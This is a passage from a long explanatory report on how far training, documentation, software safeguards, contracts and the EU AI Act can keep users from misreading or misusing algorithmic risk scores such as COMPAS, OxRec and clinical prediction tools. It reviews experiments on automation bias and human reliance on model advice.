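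Another experiment used a one-sentence warning. Researchers paid 225 online workers to predict whether 40 real defendants would reoffend within two years. A third of the workers saw only a description of each defendant, and another third saw the description and the COMPAS score. The rest saw both, with a note that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. Workers were right 54.2% of the time with only the description, 51.0% with the score added, and 53.5% with the score and the note. Neither the score nor the note made a statistically significant difference. COMPAS alone was right about 65% of the time.

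The note had little chance of helping because the workers had gained nothing from the score in the first place. It also gave them no way to tell which scores to doubt. Judges might respond differently, since they know more about defendants and see the same warnings repeatedly. They might understand the warnings better, or stop reading them.

### Learning from outcomes

Users might learn how far to trust a score by finding out what happened to the people scored. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked laypeople to predict reoffending in fifty Florida cases. Participants answered once on their own and again after seeing a program's prediction. The program was right for 68% of defendants, and the researchers told participants so.

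In one version, participants learned the true outcome after every case. This feedback made them no more likely to follow the program, even when its early predictions were mostly right. Paying them for correct answers did not make them more responsive to the program either, but paying them to follow it did. An employer that rewards agreement with a score will probably get more agreement, even if its training encourages independent judgement.

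Feedback may still improve people's own predictions. When Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem withheld it from lay participants, human performance fell well below that of COMPAS, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. One possible reason is that people tend to ignore the base rate, and Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that feedback reduces this tendency. A trainer could tell staff the base rate instead of waiting years for feedback on outcomes.

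Lu and Yin found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that when people get little information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. Agreement is a poor test of a model, because a user who is confidently wrong will trust a model that makes the same mistakes.

A trainer could give staff the model's measured accuracy instead. In experiments with laypeople, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* found that trust depended on both the accuracy researchers stated and the accuracy participants observed. But a model's stated accuracy usually comes from the developer's own test data. Training nurses with Epic's original figures for its sepsis model, for example, could have given them too much confidence in the alerts. The figure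 needs to come from the organisation's own cases, or at least from similar ones.

### Courses in AI literacy

Some courses teach what AI systems in general can and can't do, rather than focusing on one score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

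Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors were offered its ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

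The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors even after 20 hours of training. Under the plan registered in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), every doctor took the course first, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the trial does not show that the training failed. Without training, doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Anyone who gives some weight to useful advice will do worse when it is wrong, but giving it weight may still be sensible.

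The trial tested a chatbot's diagnostic advice, not a risk score. A plausible medical argument may persuade a doctor in ways that a number does not. A doctor can also check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, while a parole board cannot check whether someone will reoffend when it makes its decision.

An earlier trial in Pakistan found the opposite problem, that doctors failed to benefit from some of a chatbot's good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors who could use the chatbot scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, but the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The article presents the result as showing a critical need for AI education. Since both groups had taken the training, however, the difference between their scores measures the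 benefit of having the chatbot, not of the course.

Students may also struggle to tell whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether it had made their answers better. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led discussion. They describe no comparison group without the lecture.

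Evidence from other students is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI-literacy teaching improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It cites a 2025 study by Aru and others that found a short course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Both results may be right, because asking a chatbot better questions and recognising a wrong answer are different skills.

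A comparison of military cadets and civilians gives some reason for optimism about training. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify military targets with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm came closer than the public's to the level it deserved.

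West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but it also selects them and trains them for high-stakes decisions. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually careful. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training caused the difference.

### What professional experience adds

Knowing the subject may protect people better than knowing about AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

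| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested rating was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the right one more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. They did better because they could read the image for themselves. An experienced probation officer can't see what a client will do over the next two years, and seldom finds out whether earlier forecasts were right. Experience may therefore protect less against a wrong risk score.

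General courses could at least teach users about dataset shift. Chiang and Yin (2022) ran the experiment most relevant to out-of-scope use. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, they studied tutorials for people using a model on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. They found that tutorials could help people rely on the model more appropriately, depending on their form.

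Users who have learned that models can fail on unfamiliar data still need to know what counts as unfamiliar for a particular score. Dutch probation workers could not have worked out from general principles that OxRec's scores were too low for people with psychosis.

### Practice with the form and with the tool's errors

Training in how to fill in an assessment has a more obvious purpose, since a trainer can check whether many of the answers are correct. Flores, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2006) found that the LSI-R, a reoffending tool that staff complete after an interview, predicted a return to prison better at agencies that had formally trained their staff. Agencies that pay for training may also be better run in other ways, so training may not explain the whole difference. Such training can make scores more accurate, but staff can still treat them as certainties.

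Another kind of practice lets users see the tool fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 people to run a simulation of a space cabin's life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though some over-trust remained. Participants could check a diagnosis against other readings from the system, whereas a user of a risk score can check the facts that went into it but not the prediction itself.

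*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more elaborate exercise with 234 online participants. They decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was right in eight out of ten cases. They judged ten reviews, did some training and then judged ten more.

In the training, participants "debugged" the model's advice on eight reviews. The screen highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. Participants corrected any misleading highlights, said whether they thought the advice was right, and then learned the answers. The researchers hoped that this would teach them when to trust the model, but the results were disappointing:

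| | Before the exercise | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Participants became less willing to accept good advice and no better at rejecting bad advice. A control group judged the same eight reviews without the exercise. The change in reliance did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, so it is unclear whether the exercise itself did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

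The choice of examples may be part of the reason. The model was wrong in half of the training cases but in only a fifth of the real ones, so the exercise made it look much less reliable than it was. Participants already thought the model was right in only about six cases out of ten. A trainer who wants to show staff a tool's worst errors could also tell them how common such errors are.

Kawakami and colleagues (2023) studied a task closer to the work that risk scores support, in which novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with the help of a model's predictions. With practice, the novices came to disagree with the model in ways similar to those of experienced workers. They also learned to use details in the written reports that the model could not take into account.

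This skill is useful because the Douglas County tool also did not use the new report. But matching experienced workers does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In Allegheny County, experienced call screeners still investigated most of the families whom the software had wrongly marked "mandatory".

### Judging before seeing the score

To prevent anchoring, an organisation can also have users record their own judgement before they see the score. Anchoring can be strong. In another experiment, the researchers who tested the one-sentence COMPAS warning raised the scores by up to three points for some participants and lowered them by up to three for others. When participants then rated the same defendants' risk themselves, their ratings averaged 5.96 with the raised scores and 3.88 with the lowered ones.

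The evidence is mixed on whether users do better if they make their own estimate before seeing the tool's. Green and Chen found that laypeople made better predictions about defendants this way. But when Fogliato and colleagues ran a similar experiment using cases of offenders from Pennsylvania, participants performed nearly the same in either order. Those who judged first even ended up closer to the tool's estimates. Participants spent a median of ten seconds on each case, so many of them may not have held their initial opinions firmly.

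*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses the Pennsylvania experiment and questions whether the two orders were equivalent. It concludes that judging first can improve people's reliance on the tool, but does not necessarily help them recognise when the tool is likely to be better than they are.

Professionals seem to hold on to their first judgement more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw an AI program's results from the start, and others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the program less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis. Diagnosing first took no extra time overall.

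The program was more accurate than the radiologists, so they lost accuracy when they ignored it. But those who saw its results from the start gained only a little accuracy, because they also accepted some of its mistakes. Whether radiologists saw the results before or after making their own judgment made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. One worrying side effect of judging first was that radiologists who disagreed with the program were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

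Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that order has a similar effect in people. Both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view.

In these studies of professionals, making a judgment before seeing the tool's prediction mainly reduces the tool's influence. As in the example with 100 disagreements, this helps only if users are right often enough when they disagree with the tool, or can tell which of its predictions to reject. It might help a county whose staff have time to investigate, but hurt a court whose judges predict worse than the tool.

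Judging first also leaves a record of what the user thought before seeing the score, which is useful whether the user or the score is more accurate. If the Dutch software had stored these judgements, the probation service could have counted how often OxRec changed a worker's mind and checked whether those changes improved the predictions.

### Adding a second opinion

The clearest benefit in a trial with professionals came from giving them more information about each piece of advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

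Half of the doctors also saw two "nudges", or prompts meant to influence how carefully they read the advice. One was the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test. The other was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic-light colour, which was the average of ratings from three other AI models. The doctors who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

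All the doctors had already been trained to use a chatbot. The trial's registry entry required at least ten hours of instruction, including hands-on practice. The trial therefore shows that trained doctors can benefit from extra help, but not whether untrained doctors would have benefited as much. It also tested both nudges together, so it can't show whether either would work alone.

The traffic light may be more than a "nudge", because it gave doctors new evidence about which recommendations to doubt, whereas the Wisconsin warnings apply equally to every COMPAS score. But the traffic light works only if the other models can detect the error. Errors that researchers planted in one chatbot's advice may be easier for other models to detect than mistakes that all the models tend to make.

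An organisation could do something similar for risk scores by showing what several models predict for the same person. A GP who saw 10% on one calculator and 4% on another would know to look more closely. But models built from the same records can all lack the same crucial fact, or all predict arrests when the judge wants to know about crimes. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a display would help judges or probation officers make better decisions.

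### What a trained user still cannot detect or change

A user who had mastered everything on the Partnership on AI's list could read a 35% risk correctly, enter the data properly and recognise people for whom the developer had ruled the tool out. They would still be unable to detect or change several things:

- Most errors in the code, such as the swapped formulas in OxRec.
- Wrong percentages. Suppose an officer sees 40 people a year with a score of 20%. About eight should reoffend, but chance alone could easily produce anything from three to 13. If their true risk were 30%, about 12 would reoffend, so the officer could not reliably notice the error within a year even after learning every outcome.
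- What a detained defendant would have done on release, or how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment.
- A hidden choice of outcome, such as medical spending in place of medical need.
- The cut-off and its consequences, such as the Polish ministry's targets for the size of each profile.
- The time available for each case.

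## What developers can be taught and what they can build in

Developers can find many of the errors that users can't, because they have the formula, the original records and the test results. But much of what they know never reaches the user. For example, OxRec's developers knew that the Dutch version did not account for severe mental illness, but the probation service did not tell its workers that scores for people with psychosis were too low.

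### What training changes

In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 AI engineers to write algorithms that predicted people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the data and the engineers' incentives. They gave some engineers a reminder about bias or technical advice on avoiding it. They then compared the predictions with the true performance of about 20,000 people.

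Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because they worked harder and responded more to incentives when they had good data. Engineers who showed less gender bias on a psychological test did not write less biased code. An employer may therefore achieve more by collecting better records than by trying to change its engineers' attitudes. However, the experiment did not test whether engineers would explain a model's limits or prevent its use outside its intended scope.

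Other research measures only what developers say they would do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, gave 11 written dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider the code, published by a large computing society, had no observed effect on their answers. A full course might do more than one instruction, but it is hard to find good evidence that courses in responsible AI lead to better risk scores.

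Some of what developers need to know isn't technical. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to help decide which arrested people could join a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution. Only people it rated "moderate" risk were eligible. Its creators called the outcome it predicted "offender dangerousness". In *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, Yeung and Harkens (2023) object that people under arrest are not yet "offenders", because no court has convicted them. A custody officer who sees that term may treat the person's guilt as settled, however accurate the model is.

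Yeung and Harkens argue that developers usually treat the legal setting as irrelevant "noise" and cannot be expected to apply public law correctly alone. They want legal experts to work with developers throughout, and authorities to reject any tool they cannot show to be lawful. They base this on three case studies and do not test whether such teams build better tools. But a lawyer would probably have questioned the word "offender", and a statistics course would not have taught a developer to do so.

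### Documents that state a score's scope

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it may fail. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and included an entry for out-of-scope uses. A card for the original OxRec could list preventive detention and use with forensic psychiatric patients under that entry, since its developers ruled out both.

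From January 2025, American health-records software needed something similar to keep its federal certification. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software. For each predictive tool, the developer had to disclose 31 items, including who funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. One item, "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers the tasks, situations and groups for which the developer warns against using the tool. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

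The government abolished the requirement in October 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, had proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria and revising seven, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes only 14, but it still ends the AI disclosure requirement, as proposed. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers of certified software also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

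The change takes effect on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about AI in hospitals. ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for other federal rules. A large majority of the public comments were against the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

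That objection seems right. If clinicians don't open the cards, the cards can't stop a nurse on a night shift from misusing a score. But a hospital committee needs to read a card only once to reject a tool that nobody has tested on children. How often clinicians opened the cards doesn't show whether this happened. To find out, ONC would have had to study which tools hospitals bought and switched on.

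A model card is also useful only if the developer fills it in. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections on limitations and evaluation, which a buyer would need to judge a model's scope, were among those they most often left empty. Few of these models are risk scores, and the federal rule was stricter than Hugging Face, where cards are voluntary, so hospital software may have had fuller cards.

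Published papers about medical tools have similar gaps. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed papers on 130 tools that were in clinical use, had been tested in practice or were open to the public. Of these tools, 64 sorted patients into classes such as "low risk" and "high risk", but the papers explained the rule for only 35 of them. In 17 of those 35, the threshold was arbitrary. One tool, for example, labelled patients "low risk" below 50% and "high risk" above 75%, without any clinical reason for those figures.

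### What reaches the screen

Of the 130 tools Gray and colleagues reviewed, 90 displayed uncertainty in some way, but 68 of those did so only with a bare probability, such as "risk of X = 70%". They cite just six that gave an interval around a probability or other score. Another six used a frequency, such as "10 out of 100".

A bare probability can leave it unclear what the tool is predicting. BASH-GN is a public calculator for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. In one test it produced the result "30.9% - low risk". Gray and colleagues point out that this could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, or that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or for 31% of the time she is asleep. The developers presumably know which they meant, and if it was the first, they could have stated on the screen that about 31 in every 100 similar patients have the disorder.

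Gray and colleagues worry that even this wording describes an average, while the doctor has to decide about one patient. But any risk score describes a group, and the longer sentence at least makes that clear.

An interval shows how well the developer could estimate the figure. If BASH-GN gave 29% to 33%, a doctor could treat 31% as a stable estimate for similar patients. If it gave 5% to 95%, the doctor should ignore the result. But an interval doesn't show whether the developer chose the wrong outcome to predict, and a model built from very many unsuitable records can have very narrow intervals.

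### Refusing and flagging unsuitable cases

The simplest way to prevent out-of-scope use is for the software to reject cases the developer has ruled out. British GPs had to remember not to use QRISK2 for people over 85 or with type 1 diabetes. Software can check the patient's age and diagnoses and, if the patient is out of scope, show the reason instead of a percentage.

This works only if the record contains the relevant fact. A patient whose diabetes is missing from the file will still get a score. So will a Dutch offender with psychosis, because OxRec has no question about psychosis. The software also can't detect how someone will use the score. COMPAS gives the same number to a probation officer planning treatment and to a judge deciding on a sentence.

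Refusal can also leave staff without a score when they most need one. If Epic's sepsis model required a blood count before giving a score, it would give no early alert for the 30% of Michigan's sepsis visits that met the definition in the first hour without a blood count.

A patient can also have values that are each within the tested range but form a combination that the developer rarely or never saw. Suppose two blood measurements usually rise and fall together, with a correlation r of 0.8. If x and y are a patient's distances from the two averages in standard deviations, a common measure of how unusual the patient is, called the Mahalanobis distance, is D, where

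D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both measurements has a D² of 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4. A patient who is two above average on one and two below on the other has a D² of 14.4 / 0.36, or 40. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about 11% of the original patients were at least as unusual as the first patient. About two in a billion would be as unusual as the second, so for that patient the software should warn the doctor that the model has probably never been tried on anyone similar.

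A score that triggers such a warning may still be right, since the formula may work for unusual patients too. More seriously, the software can miss dataset shift when every person resembles people in the original data. In the toy example's second region, new convictions were much rarer, but a 22-year-old with a prior conviction looks exactly like those in the original data. The software would still return 35% instead of 17%, with no warning.

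Checking a whole group at once can help. In the toy data, 35% of people were under 25. If 70% of the people in a new prison are that young, software that compares the two groups will detect the difference, even though no individual is unusual. But this check also uses only the facts entered into the formula, so it can't detect a change in how often people reoffend.

### Withholding an uncertain score

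Software can also withhold a score, or just its label, when the interval is too wide. Riley and colleagues' small heart-attack model gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%. If "high risk" began at 20%, that interval would include risks on both sides of the threshold. The screen could show the interval without a label, although the doctor would still have to decide what to do.

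Withholding scores in unclear cases improves decisions only if the people who decide those cases instead are more accurate than the tool. Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people. It is right about 90% of the 800 clear cases and 60% of the 200 unclear ones, which makes 720 + 120 = 840 correct predictions. If it gives no prediction in the unclear cases, its developer can advertise 90% accuracy instead of 84%. But the total number of correct decisions falls to 830 if staff are right in 55% of the unclear cases, and rises to 860 if they are right in 70%.

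A developer therefore needs to test the tool and the staff together. Of the 130 tools in Gray and colleagues' review, only one had such a test for its "unsure" result. Its developers checked whether marking some predictions as uncertain reduced missed cases.

Withholding scores may also affect minorities more than others, because a model usually has less data on them and its intervals for them tend to be wider. If a clinic treats patients without a score more slowly, withholding scores to guard against bad predictions could put those patients at a disadvantage. Staff may also take a missing score to mean that a person is safe, or that something is wrong with them.

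### Testing the installed software

A developer can supply a set of test cases with the correct results, and each customer can run them after installing or updating the software. Someone has to choose the cases carefully. Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps the toy formula's two weights, so that a prior conviction counts for 0.6 and being under 25 counts for 0.8:

| Prior conviction | Under 25 | Correct score | Score with swapped weights |
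|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12% | 12% |
| No | Yes | 20% | 23% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 35% |

A tester who tried only the lowest-risk and highest-risk cases would find nothing wrong. Test cases need to cover each predictor by itself, every version of the formula, and scores close to each threshold. A few such cases would have quickly revealed that OxRec's formulas were swapped.

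The QRISK2 fault arose before the calculation began, so testing the formula alone would have missed it. A test therefore has to start with a complete sample record and follow it through to the score shown on the screen.

Even then, the test shows only that the installed software matches the developer's model, not that the model is good or suits the people the customer will score. If the formula is secret, the customer also depends on the vendor for the correct results.

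### Watching for drift

Software can also compare its predictions with what happened and raise an alarm when they differ too much. If 500 people each have a score of 20%, about 100 should have the outcome, and the alarm could sound when the count falls outside 82 to 118, the range that chance would usually produce.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If half of the 500 people have a true risk of 28% and the other half 12%, about 70 people in the first half and 30 in the second will have the outcome. The total is the expected 100, so the software raises no alarm unless it checks the two halves separately. It would need a list of groups to compare, and getting a clear result would take longer for small groups.

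Monitoring also takes time. A tool that predicts reoffending within two years can't be fully checked until two years after its first use, and QRISK2 would need ten years. A sepsis model can be fully checked within days. Successful treatment can also trigger a monitoring alert by preventing the outcomes the model predicted, so someone has to find the cause of the alert before changing the formula.

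### What contracts and licences can restrict

Some misuse happens after the developer's software has produced the score. Chicago's model did not determine whether the people on its list got a visit from a charity worker or attention from a detective. A developer also can't stop an employer from giving clerks too little time to question the result, as happened in Poland.

Hospitals can influence some of these decisions through contracts. Now that the federal disclosures are ending, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand all 31 items in their purchase agreements and again with every model update. It also advises them to monitor the tools themselves and record how often staff override them. A large hospital chain can probably insist on such terms more easily than a small clinic can, whereas a federal rule would have protected both equally.

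Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted treatment approvals shows what a customer can find by checking. These tools do not produce risk scores, but the contractors have a similar incentive to hide problems because they earn part of the savings from refusals. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six contractors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%. If reviewers overturned no approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The public learned of the problems only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

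Developers can also use licences to restrict what customers do with the scores, since a warning alone may not be enough. The Wisconsin corrections department's presentence report on Loomis cautioned against using COMPAS to decide how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor cited the scores anyway and risked nothing by doing so. A licence could have forbidden the department to pass the scores to sentencing courts, and the department would have risked losing the software if it broke the terms.

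Such a licence works only if the company finds out about the misuse and is willing to act against a paying customer. It is also harder to enforce when the formula is public, since anyone can program a copy. Keeping the formula secret would give the developer more control, but publication helped the Dutch inspectors find the mistakes in OxRec.

The person scored is usually not a party to the contract and may be unable to enforce it. The families suing UnitedHealth were in a stronger position because the patients' own plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A criminal defendant has no such agreement with the company that built the score or the department that bought it.

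## What the law requires of training and human oversight

Several laws now require training for users, human oversight of the software, or both. Unlike contracts and licences, which bind only the parties who sign them, laws can apply to every developer and every organisation that uses a score.

### The EU's AI Act and its dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties on training and human oversight between "providers", who develop an AI system, and "deployers", who use it in their work. Most of these duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software that helps law enforcement estimate whether someone will commit a crime. In July 2026 the EU weakened one duty and postponed others through a law known as the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

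| Article | Who must comply | Main demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers and deploying organisations | Support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 (reworded 27 July 2026) |
| 5(1)(d) | Developers and deploying organisations | Do not predict crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| 13 | Developers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions for use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
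| 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Make human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisations using high-risk systems | Follow the instructions and assign trained overseers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as criminal justice, and the 2028 date to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including some medical devices. Criminal justice scores originally had to comply from August 2026, but the deadline was postponed because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

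If a system reached the market before the relevant date, the rules for high-risk systems apply only once its developer makes a significant change to its design. Until then, the developer can keep selling identical copies. If the system is meant for public authorities, they and the developer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For private users the exemption has no end date, which could discourage repairs, because a developer who is unsure whether recalibrating a drifting score counts as a significant change has a reason not to do it.

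### Training as an effort, not a result

Article 4 is already in force and covers AI systems of every kind. Until July 2026, organisations had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two versions.

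Another law firm's guide, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls the new version an "obligation of means", which means an organisation must still act but does not have to achieve a set result. The EU said it made the change because the stricter duty burdened organisations, particularly small ones.

The measures must still take account of what staff already know, the context in which they use the system, and the people they use it on. A general course on chatbots would therefore not suit probation officers who read risk scores. But an inspector who finds that staff can't interpret a score will now struggle to prove a breach if the organisation offered training. The Dutch podcast that compared workers' judgement to a coin toss was also a training measure, but the information it gave was wrong and seems unlikely to support anyone's literacy.

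### Instructions, oversight and support

A high-risk system must come with instructions for use. *Article 13* on the European Commission's AI Act website lists what they must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups.

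Under such a rule, OxRec's instructions should have warned that the missing question about severe mental illness made some scores too low. But the list does not mention calibration by name, so a developer might report a good AUC without revealing that the percentages are wrong. The instructions also go to the deploying organisation, which may not pass them on to the staff who read the scores.

Developers' instructions must also cover risks that arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as well as from intended use. After *State v. Loomis*, the developer of a probation tool would struggle to argue that its use in sentencing was unforeseeable.

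According to *Article 14* on the European Commission's website, the developer must deliver a high-risk system in a form that allows the people overseeing it to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A developer could probably partly meet the last requirement with an on-screen warning. However, in the experiments on such warnings, people changed their estimates but not their bail decisions.

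*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias, and examines how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. Awareness would not have given Polish job-centre clerks more time for each case. The article warns only about trusting a system too much, but the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study made worse decisions by rejecting a system's advice.

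The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except where the law considers this disproportionate in policing or border control. The Act has no such rule for risk scores. A second person can check a match by comparing the two faces, but is no better able than the first to check a prediction of what someone will do in two years.

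Article 26 covers some of what Article 14 leaves out. The deploying organisation must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support, according to *Article 26* on the European Commission's website. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the changes of July 2026 kept this wording. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the article does not define the term and leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources.

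The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for checking a score that predicts reoffending within two years, because the organisation could delete the logs before the outcomes are known. But the article also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a supervisor could insist on longer.

Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend its use of a system, and promptly inform the developer and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This rule would have made it much harder for the Dutch probation service to justify using OxRec for seven months after learning of its faults.

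### Banned, high-risk or outside the Act

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling here means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

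According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the inspectorate classified OxRec as a high-risk system, although at first sight it fits the description of a banned one. The inspectorate's reason was that a probation worker makes the final assessment and does not base it on profiling alone. A summary of the Commission's guidelines by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also places tools that support human assessments of reoffending in the high-risk group.

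So the worker's judgement keeps OxRec legal, and it matters whether workers actually exercise it. Workers had told the inspectors that the score sometimes settled doubtful cases. The score is still not the sole basis for the assessment, but the Act does not specify how much independent judgement is enough. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

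These requirements apply only if OxRec is AI. The probation service maintained that it is not, because it does not keep learning while staff use it. The inspectors replied that the Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, so adapting is optional. The definition does require a system to infer from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. In the inspectors' view, OxRec meets this requirement because a computer derived its weights from the Swedish prison records.

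Bijlsma and colleagues find this reasoning plausible but not conclusive. The Commission's guidelines exclude very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but OxRec does more than that. A better argument for excluding it is that people chose its predictors and how they combine, and the computer estimated only the weights. A neural network, by contrast, can learn from data that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group.

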